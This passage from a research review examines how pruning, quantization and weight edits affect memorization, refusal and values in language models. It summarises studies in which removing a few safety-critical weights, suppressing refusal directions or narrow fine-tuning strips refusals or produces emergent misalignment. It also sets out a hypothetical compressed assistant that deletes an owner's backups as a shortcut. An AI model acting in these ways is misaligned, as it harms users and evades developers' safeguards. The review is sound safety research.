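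The researchers tested verbatim recall by giving the model 64 tokens from a memorized training passage and checking whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. The original model did so for 99.9% of the passages and the edited model for 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples of memorized passages to learn which weights to remove, reduced recall to 6.0% on the training passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations.

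Other abilities suffered much less, and to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recall | 3–16% |

On one set of trivia questions, the edited model kept 95% of its accuracy when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, but 83% when it had to answer from memory. The damage to arithmetic could be very narrow. In one word problem, the original and edited models both worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original gave the correct total of 260 and the edited model gave 220. On a test of multi-step calculations, accuracy dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original and below the range in the table.

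Accuracy fell especially sharply on rare facts. On questions about who runs a company, it fell by 78% relative to the original, while on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, it changed by only a few points. The ordering of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from data on a different model.

Removing low-curvature components can also improve a network. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on images, 10% of which had random labels that a network can learn only by memorizing them. After they removed the low-curvature components, the classifier reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

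The results leave some doubt about how much curvature itself explains. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by searching for edits that suppressed memorization, so the large loss of recall partly reflects that search. They also tried deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, a kind of low-rank approximation that uses no curvature data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as the curvature edit, and the model still recalled 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. It worked less well in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recalled 39.6% of the quotations, compared with 27.7% after the curvature edit.

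Measurements on the unedited model give curvature more support. At one layer, memorized text produced activations 23% stronger than other text did along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, other text produced activations 26% stronger than memorized text did. Arithmetic problems resembled memorized text and logic problems resembled other text, which matches how much the edit harmed each ability.

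### Sharp for one item, flat on average

These findings seem to contradict earlier research, which found that the loss curves unusually sharply around memorized examples. A small change to the relevant weights can ruin a network's recall of a passage it has memorized. Deleting the flattest components should therefore have spared memorized text.

Merullo and colleagues resolve the paradox by distinguishing the curvature for one item from the average over many. Each memorized item has high curvature, but in its own direction. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages. Each passage depends on a private direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. All the passages also use a shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each of them. Averaged over all passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared one still has 1. An edit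 that removes the flattest directions first will therefore delete all 1,000 private directions before it removes the shared one.

Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling out, but that is less accurate because the curvature in a Fisher matrix is never negative. The mixture formula applies here too, with each passage as its own rare kind of input.

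Image generators also show a difference between averages and individual items. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that average curvature over the training images rose as models began to copy those images, but the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it. They measured curvature with respect to the images, not the weights, so the result is only a loose parallel.

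### Compression and rare classes

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how often each class appears and measure how much accuracy it loses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were larger than the gains, so a small group of classes accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

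Quantization to 8 bits affected between 119 and 144 classes, depending on the method, and 16-bit storage affected 58. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear affected by chance. The 16-bit result is close to that, but the effect of heavy pruning is far too large to be explained by chance.

Hooker and colleagues also found that, at 90% pruning, the pruned networks usually gave a different answer from the unpruned ones on about one image in ten. The unpruned networks were right about only 40% of these images, compared with 77% overall, and people who inspected a sample judged 20% of them to have a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. So pruning changed many answers that were doubtful to begin with. It also made networks more fragile on unusual inputs. When the experimenters added one kind of visual noise, heavily pruned networks were 40%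 less accurate than unpruned networks on the same images.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, connected such differences to curvature. They proved that a group's extra loss after pruning has an upper limit of approximately

(size of the group's gradient) × d + ½ × (largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian) × d²,

where d is the distance the weights move. The second term follows the same logic as the mixture formula, because it depends on curvature for that group's data alone. The gradient term is an additional danger. Training brings the average gradient close to zero, but the gradients of individual groups can still be large if they cancel. With two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be nine times as large as the other's for the average to be zero. A shift that slightly helps the majority can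 then harm the minority nine times as much per person.

In the paper's experiments on face photographs, the largest group made up 42% of the data and lost no accuracy as pruning increased. The smallest group made up 7%, and its accuracy started lower and fell sharply. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee this outcome.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the pattern depends on the pruning method, applying four methods to two kinds of network using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray training data, the most common label appeared 507 times as often as the rarest. With all four methods, rarer conditions generally lost accuracy at lower levels of pruning and had lost more by the time 95% of the weights were removed, although some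 individual conditions did not follow the trend.

The size of the loss varied a lot between methods. SNIP, which scores each weight by its size times the gradient of the training loss, preserved rare classes best. But Khalid and colleagues trained the networks on the medical images after pruning them with SNIP. When they pruned the smallest weights instead, they used networks that were already trained and did not retrain them. Some of SNIP's advantage may therefore come from the training after pruning.

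They also mapped which regions of an image influenced each prediction. How much these maps changed depended mainly on the pruning method, not on how common the condition was. Compression can therefore affect a network's accuracy on a class differently from the evidence the network uses to recognise that class.

These experiments support the general point that an average can hide damage concentrated in a few cases, but they don't separate rarity in training from rarity in use. A rare disease provides few training examples, so the network may learn it poorly and make uncertain predictions that any disturbance can change. Refusal can be rare in ordinary use even though developers trained it on thousands of examples, so we can't infer from the image results how well a disposition like refusal survives simplification.

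### Are values more like reasoning or like rare facts?

Merullo and colleagues did not measure refusals, bias, stated preferences or any other value-laden behaviour, so their results apply to values only by analogy. Values should survive as well as logical reasoning did if they rely on mechanisms that a model uses constantly, but they could disappear with little change in the benchmarks if they are more like a collection of rarely used facts.

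One argument for shared machinery is that avoiding harm is relevant to thousands of topics, and one mechanism for all of them would take less capacity than thousands of separate ones. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues provide some evidence for a shared mechanism in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They trained models to stop refusing requests in narrow domains such as cybersecurity, and found that the models could then give malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Damage would be unlikely to spread this way if every topic had its own independent mechanism.

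A direction's average stiffness also rises when several topics share it. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful topics and each accounts for one request in a million. With the numbers from the worked example, a direction used for only one topic has an average eigenvalue of 0.00105. A direction used for all of them matters for one request in a thousand and has an average eigenvalue of about 0.051. The compression method would now keep it and discard the competing direction at 0.01. However, this protection depends on the calibration data containing harmful requests at their natural rate. If the data consist of encyclopedia articles, the method could still discard a mechanism shared by every kind of refusal.

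Safety alignment might depend on narrow machinery because it comes late in training and concerns situations that are uncommon in ordinary text. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, the least common kinds of fact suffered most. A model might also have learned many specific rules about what to refuse instead of one general aversion to harm. Each rule would then be as easy to lose as a memorized passage.

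*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* contains evidence for both views. It describes a model that developed broad misconduct after fine-tuning made only nine very small additions to its weights. Some of the additions produced misconduct specific to the subject of the training examples, while the rest produced general misconduct. But like the work of Mushtaq and colleagues, this experiment made a model worse through training, so it doesn't show where the original model's good behaviour was stored.

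A value may also have a shared part and a narrow part. Guo and colleagues found that after brief fine-tuning on harmless examples, a model's internal activations still carried a signal for refusing harmful requests, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the late layers. The shared part would then be the ability to recognise harm, and the narrow part would be the link from that ability to refusal. They studied only fine-tuning, so the idea that compression would also break this link remains a hypothesis.

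### Where the argument could fail

The worked example uses the quadratic approximation to predict a change of 1 nat, far above the 0.02 nats that Ji and colleagues allowed when they tested that approximation. The example therefore shows that the effect would be large, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size. Springer and colleagues write that the Fisher matrix also changes as the weights move, so treating it as fixed is valid only in a "vanishingly small neighborhood" of the original model.

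The quadratic approximation can also make a behaviour look more secure than it is. Suppose a model refuses a request with a probability of 99.9%. Small changes to the weights barely affect this probability because it is so close to its maximum, but a larger change could reduce it to 50%. If the log-odds of refusing fall in proportion to the change, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.024 nats, when the true value is 0.69. A direction that controls a firm refusal can therefore look sloppy, even when measured on harmful requests.

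This may partly explain why the models Guo and colleagues tested complied with more than half of the harmful test requests after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The result is odd because additional safety training had reduced the largest eigenvalues on harmful requests by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which seems to imply more robust refusal.

Another possible weakness is that rare behaviour may rely on the same weights as common behaviour. Few people ask a chatbot to evaluate a Boolean expression (a formula built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"), but the edited OLMo model did slightly better on such problems than the original. Rare behaviour is at risk only when it relies on weights that ordinary inputs don't use.

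But the overlap has to be nearly complete to give much protection. Suppose the stiff direction for a rare request combines directions that are stiff on common inputs with directions that are sloppy on them. If 10% of its squared length lies in the common stiff directions, the compression method will preserve that part, but it can still shift the weights by 0.2 along the rest. With the earlier numbers, this shift changes the output for the rare request by 0.9 nats instead of 1. To reduce the change to 0.01 nats, 99% of the squared length would have to lie in the common stiff directions.

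The example also assumes that compression moves the weights far in exactly the wrong direction. Pruning may do this when it deletes a whole component, but the errors from simple rounding are close to random. If rounding moves every weight independently by about 0.001, it moves the model by only about 0.001 along any given direction. Movement along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 50 then changes the output for the rare request by 0.000025 nats, so it would take 40,000 such directions to reach 1 nat. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that 8-bit quantization affected far fewer classes than heavy pruning. More advanced rounding methods are riskier because they adjust the rounding so that errors cancel on the calibration data, which can concentrate the errors in directions that look sloppy on that data.

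Finally, many small changes can add up. Merullo and colleagues deleted only components with low curvature, but together the deletions raised the average loss on ordinary text by 0.18 nats. Effects may accumulate faster on rare inputs, because directions that act independently on common inputs can all push a rare decision the same way. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time, and removing any one of 100 directions shifts the log-odds of refusing by 0.05. Removing one direction lowers the refusal rate to 98.95% at most. Removing all 100 could lower it to about 98% if the shifts have random signs, but would lower it to 40% if they all favour compliance. Testing the directions one at a time would not reveal this larger drop.

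## Is safe behaviour stored in a small part of the weights?

In 2024, researchers found that damaging about 3% of the weights in two chat models was enough to stop them refusing harmful requests. Later work found no region of the weights that serves safety alone, which suggests that the 3% don't contain everything a model needs to refuse. Compression might change a model's habit of refusing without changing its values, or the reverse.

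### Weights that matter for refusals but not for other tasks

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used importance scores from pruning methods, which estimate how much a model's outputs or loss would change if a given weight were set to zero. These scores depend on the data used to compute them, so they computed one set on harmful requests that the model had declined and another on ordinary instructions with answers.

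Both datasets were necessary because declining a request takes general skills. The model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful and write a grammatical reply. A weight that helps with grammar will score highly on both datasets, so a weight that scores highly only on the refusals is more likely to be specific to safety.

About 3% of the weights fitted that description. Removing them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of compliance with harmful test requests from zero to over 90%. A similar analysis of low-rank components found a share of about 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of the 4,096 components in a matrix. Results for the larger model were similar.

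Three percent of this model is still about 200 million weights, and losing them reduced its general ability. Wei and colleagues measured this ability as average accuracy on six benchmarks. The original model scored 58%, and the altered ones stayed above 50%. Three of the benchmarks offer two possible answers and the others usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A model at 50% has therefore lost almost 40% of the original's advantage over guessing. Some of the low-rank changes did less damage, and one left accuracy at 58% while the model complied with 71% of harmful requests in normal use.

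Ordinary tasks also depended on the weights that scored highest on refusals. Deleting those weights reduced average accuracy to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. The 3% are the weights left after excluding those that ordinary tasks also rely on heavily. The overlap between weights important for refusals and weights important for ordinary tasks was larger in attention layers than in the layers that process each position in the text separately.

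If refusal were stored in the weights that matter most for it, freezing them should protect it during further training, but this made little difference when Wei and colleagues tried it. They froze two-thirds of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. The model then complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when they froze nothing. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the original mechanism.

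These results come from one old family of models. The test also counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, so nonsense would have counted too.

### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that a single direction in each model's activations largely determined whether it refused a request.

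Later work has complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each direction, and any mixture of them, influenced refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals concerning crime, hate speech, incomplete questions, and requests that assumed the model had a body. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. (Identical directions have a cosine of 1, perpendicular ones 0, and two random directions in a space of this size usually about 0.02.) The directions are clearly related, but when two have a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length of one lies along the other.

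Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to a topic or style.

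Suppressing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This suggests that the kinds of refusal are partly separate. A compression test that mixes them could therefore show an acceptable overall refusal rate for a model that had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

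A signal that lies along a single direction in the activations isn't necessarily produced by a small set of weights. Every layer can add to the activations along that direction, so computing the signal may involve most of the network.

### Small changes with broad effects

Very small changes to the weights can also alter a model's behaviour on almost every topic. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under other training conditions, including reinforcement learning, and linked it to features in the activations that represent a persona (the kind of character the model is portraying).

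*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced emergent misalignment in nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using examples of bad advice on a single subject. The Gemma models were harder to misalign. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-1 change to one matrix in one of the 48 layers was enough for the model to give misaligned answers to between 9.5% and 21.5% of open-ended questions, depending on the subject of the advice. This change has about 19,000 adjustable numbers, roughly one for every 780,000 weights in the model. Training all the weights produced up to 36% misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on the change being small.

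*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) found that models can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if a KL divergence term in the loss discourages wider changes. But general misalignment reached a lower loss and was more stable, which helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce it.

These 19,000 numbers probably activate a character that the model had already learned to portray, since they are unlikely to contain everything it needs to give bad answers about medicine, money and politics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful training, it compared the model's activations when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The differences lay in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects,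 with an overlap 657 times what chance would produce.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking these directions in its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the ability to portray any reckless character. Blocking the same directions after fine-tuning removed only about 36% of the misalignment. These directions were therefore necessary for the disposition to form, but it may also affect behaviour through other routes.

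Nadaf had less success finding the disposition in the weights. He edited the weights of fine-tuned models in three ways, and none removed it. All three edits used a simple translation of the persona directions from activations into weights, and the result hardly overlapped with the weight directions that fine-tuning had changed. So even a good description of a disposition in the activations may not show which weights a compression method should preserve.

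Nadaf also measured curvature along the weight directions that three misaligned models had in common. It was about seven times as high as along random directions. If the same holds on ordinary calibration data, curvature-based compression will tend to avoid moving a model along these stiff directions. Adding a random signal as strong as the persona signal to the activations produced no misalignment. Rounding errors are close to random, so this is somewhat reassuring about simple quantization, but all of Nadaf's measurements come from a single model.

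Other experiments show that the disposition doesn't have a single location. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found that suppressing a direction taken from one misaligned model cut misaligned answers in another from 20.2% to 4.5%. But this direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the direction learned through a rank-1 change to the weights at the same layer. Random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular, yet both produced misalignment. The changes they caused became more alike in later layers, where the cosine between them reached 0.42.

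In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components responsible for emergent misalignment in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned three copies on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, then ranked the attention heads by how far each one pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. The table shows how often each copy gave misaligned answers when the outputs of five of its 576 heads were replaced with the original model's.

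| Subject of the bad advice | No heads restored | Top five restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the top five. So fewer than 1% of the heads account for most of the effect in two copies and less than half of it in the third. These rates come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

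*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about how well researchers understand emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues reproduced it with a rank-1 change and then trained the model on good advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples and to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Sudden turns in the learned weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of misalignment, did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

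### Evidence against a separate safety region

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, contain a set of directions specific to safety (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025, revised 2026). For each one, they subtracted the weights of the base model, which had only learned to predict text, from those of the aligned model. They then found the dominant directions of this difference, the ones along which alignment training had moved the weights furthest.

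Ponkshe and colleagues then trained the aligned model further, on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and projected the resulting change in its weights onto the dominant directions. Projection keeps only the part of a change that lies in the chosen directions. For example, a walk of 3 metres east and 4 metres north, projected onto an east–west line, becomes 3 metres east. This projection keeps 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length, which they call the energy.

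The dominant directions kept about the same share of the harmful change as of the maths change, whereas directions specific to safety should keep more of the harmful change. Random directions also kept the same share, whether Ponkshe and colleagues drew them from the alignment difference or from a random matrix.

The effects on behaviour varied more. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions in two of the models. It gives maths accuracy for the model trained on maths and harmfulness for the one trained on harmful answers. Another language model scored harmfulness from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

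| Model | Part of the change kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| | Dominant quarter | 0.53 | 1.80 |
| | Random quarter | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| | All | 0.61 | 2.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| | Dominant quarter | 0.24 | 2.34 |
| | Random quarter | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| | All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

In the Qwen model, the dominant directions produced at least twice as much improvement in maths as the random ones, and also at least twice as much harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make training more effective, whatever its purpose.

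The Llama 2 figures fit this conclusion less well. In that model, the dominant directions produced about 3.5 times as much harm as the random ones, but only slightly more improvement in maths. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar imbalance. In larger models, these directions may have been somewhat more closely related to safety than the overall conclusion implies, but the maths scores are too coarse to be sure.

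In a second test, Ponkshe and colleagues checked whether a projection could filter out harmful learning. They trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the dominant directions. Harmfulness fell, but the gains in maths fell at a similar rate or faster.

They also compared the main directions of different weight changes, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. This is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, divided by the number of directions in the smaller set. For instance, the floor and a wall of a room have two directions each and share one, so their overlap is ½. For two random sets, the expected overlap is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions, so two random sets of 100 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space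 would overlap by about 0.024 on average.

If safety had its own region of the weights, alignment training and harmful training should overlap strongly, because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. All the overlaps were above chance, but this pair never had the largest one, and harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with alignment training. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less similar to each other than to those for maths problems.

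The results held when Ponkshe and colleagues used a different method of safety training on one model, and when they examined ten layers of another model separately. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two models they checked, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness.

Their tests cover only linear directions and fairly small models. The difference between a base model and an aligned one also includes everything the model learned about following instructions, which could easily hide a smaller change specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training base models on safe answers only. But the 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way learned too little safety to be a good test of whether a safety region exists. It scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version.

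### Why both findings can be true

A model with three weights can reproduce both results. The first weight controls how strongly the model recognises harm, the second links this recognition to refusing, and the third helps the model follow instructions. The model refuses when the product of the first two weights is large enough.

| Weight | Before alignment | After alignment | Important for refusals? | Important for ordinary tasks? |
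|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Link to refusing | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Following instructions | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |

Wei and colleagues' comparison would single out the link, because it is the only weight that matters for refusals and not for ordinary tasks. Subtracting the two versions of the model gives a different answer. The recognition weight has changed by 0, the link by 1 and the instruction-following weight by 3, so following instructions accounts for 90% of the squared change and the link for 10%. The dominant direction therefore mostly reflects following instructions. The recognition weight doesn't appear in the difference, although the model couldn't refuse without it.

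Setting the link to zero would stop every refusal, just as removing a fuse turns off the lights in a house. This doesn't mean that the link stores the model's safe behaviour, because a single number can't contain any information about which requests are harmful.

Wei and colleagues' results agree with Ponkshe and colleagues' on the main point, that refusals and ordinary tasks share most of their machinery in real networks. The weights that matter most for refusals are also essential for ordinary tasks. They still disagree about whether a small part of the network serves only refusal. Importance scores suggest that Llama 2 has such a part, but comparisons between checkpoints haven't revealed one.

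Ponkshe and colleagues reconcile their findings with the work on activations in a similar way. They accept that a researcher can find directions that strongly control refusal in one version of a model. But they dispute the assumption that these directions form a region that is specific to safety and stays in place as training continues. Some methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning rely on this assumption.

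A small link that ordinary tasks hardly use would be a weak point during compression, even if everything else were widely shared. Experiments on compressed models are needed to show whether pruning and quantization damage it.

### Refusal and goals

Information about what is harmful seems to be much more widespread in the model than the mechanism that turns it into a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested each of the 1,024 attention heads in the smaller Llama 2 model, and more than half could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads stopped refusals less selectively than removing the weights picked out by the two-dataset comparison.

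*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides more direct evidence. In the chat models it studied, activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. The two groupings differed when a model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

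This gave the researchers one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening either could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they could not tell the two apart by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which means the model still judged the requests harmless.

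The models' internal judgement of harm also largely survived fine-tuning that taught them to accept harmful requests. Guo and colleagues similarly found that a signal for refusing survived fine-tuning on harmless examples. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and proposes fine-tuning that ties them together to make suppressing refusal alone harder.

A model that loses only its refusal mechanism may therefore still recognise harm. But none of these measurements shows that a model's values survived the loss of refusal, because a model could recognise harm without wanting to avoid it.

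In emergent misalignment, a model can keep refusing harmful requests even after its values change, or at least after the character it portrays does. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment, although the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A developer who checked only the refusal rate could have missed the change.

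To find out what a compressed model has lost, researchers would need to compare it with the original in at least three ways. They could count how often each version declines harmful requests, and ask each one whether a request could cause harm. They would also need to test whether each version takes a harmful shortcut when given a harmless task. For example, the software assistant that manages disk space might be able to free some space fastest by deleting old backups, while a slower method would do no damage.

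| What compression damaged | Declines harmful requests | Recognises harm when asked | Avoids harmful shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the link to refusing | Less often | As before | As before |
| Knowledge of harm | Less often | Less often | Less often |
| Values | Possibly as before | As before | Less often |

The shortcut test would be more informative if it varied how much longer the harmless method takes. Suppose the original assistant protects the backups even when this takes an extra hour, while the compressed one deletes them to save five minutes. Both might protect the backups when doing so takes only an extra minute, so a test with a single fixed delay could miss the difference.

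The experiment would also need a control for general damage, because a less capable model may delete backups by mistake. Researchers could add random errors to the original's weights until it scored as badly as the compressed model on ordinary tasks, then compare the two on the shortcuts. They could also ask each model whether the owner would object to losing the backups. If the compressed model answers yes but deletes them anyway, and does so more often than the randomly damaged model, a change in values would explain the deletions much better than a loss of knowledge or skill.

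## What do pruning and quantization do to safety and values?

Storing a language model's weights in 8 bits usually changes its average refusal and bias scores only slightly. Most results at 4 bits are similar, although a few small models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Rounding to 2 or 3 bits and removing whole layers do damage more consistently. These averages can be misleading. Changes in individual answers may cancel out, and a compressed model may refuse less often only because it no longer understands the request.

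### Refusal after quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and storage format. Some versions used GPTQ, and others used AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), which finds the weights that multiply large activations on the calibration data and scales them so that rounding distorts them less. The rest were GGUF files, which are popular for running models on personal computers and usually need no calibration data.

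Kadadekar counted a compressed version as a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality score, based mainly on how closely its answers matched reference texts, fell by no more than 2. Such a version would pass an ordinary quality check. Nine of the 45 compressed versions met this definition, including seven of the eleven that used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

| Model | Method | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
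|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

The number of bits alone can't explain these losses. In the GGUF versions from 8 bits down to about 4, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points, according to a language model judge. At 3 bits the largest change was 8.2 points, and at 2 bits it was 16.4.

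The quality scores are a weak control for general damage. Rounding removes information, so it shouldn't improve a model by 8 points, and the rise may reflect a change in style or software. The refusal counts also depend on how refusals are counted. For one version of Mistral 7B, a keyword search and the judge differed by 65 points. Still, all nine hidden dangers kept that classification when a second judge relabelled 11,470 answers.

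The direction inside the models that separates harmful from harmless requests barely changed, and its cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every version Kadadekar checked, including those that refused far less. This fits the idea that compression can leave a model's internal signal in place while weakening its effect on the answer, although measuring a single direction may miss other changes.

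*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen3-4B. The model carried out 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding. Each figure comes from 300 requests, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Plain 4-bit rounding also raised the model's compliance with requests to deceive from 42.7% to 53.7%, a change less likely to be due to chance. Its score for following explicit instructions hardly changed, but its success on ordinary user requests fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, so it also lost some general ability.

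Earlier benchmarks gave similarly mixed results. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, and that compression could weaken or strengthen refusal.

### Refusal after pruning

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters: 2 of 16 layers in the Llama and OLMo models, 4 of 24 in SmolLM2 and 7 of 28 in Qwen 2.5. The original models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29 to 51%. But the pruned models also kept at most 7% of their original scores in maths and in calling software functions, so the lost refusals may be part of a broader loss of ability.

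Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models briefly to restore their abilities. The results for Qwen show why a single safety score can be misleading. Qwen had refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and a retraining run without safety data, it refused 50% and 6%. A balanced score, which averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on harmless ones, moved only from 73% to 72%, because the large gain in compliance with harmless requests nearly offset the large drop in refusals of unsafe ones.

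Removing smaller parts of a network can also weaken refusal. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), pruning 30% of Llama 2 7B Chat with an ordinary method reduced the accuracy of its refusal decisions to 57.5%, compared with 74.1% for a method designed to protect them. Pruning that targets unsafe behaviour can instead strengthen refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that such pruning raised a model's refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of harmful requests. The share of weights removed is therefore a poor guide to safety unless we also know how the method chose them.

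### Changed answers that cancel out

Two models with equal accuracy may get different questions right. The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 672 | 28 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| Total | 696 | 304 | 1,000 |

Compression lowers accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.6%, but 52 answers switch between right and wrong. If the compressed model also gives a different wrong answer to 36 of the 276 questions that both models get wrong, it has changed 88 of the 1,000 answers, or 8.8%.

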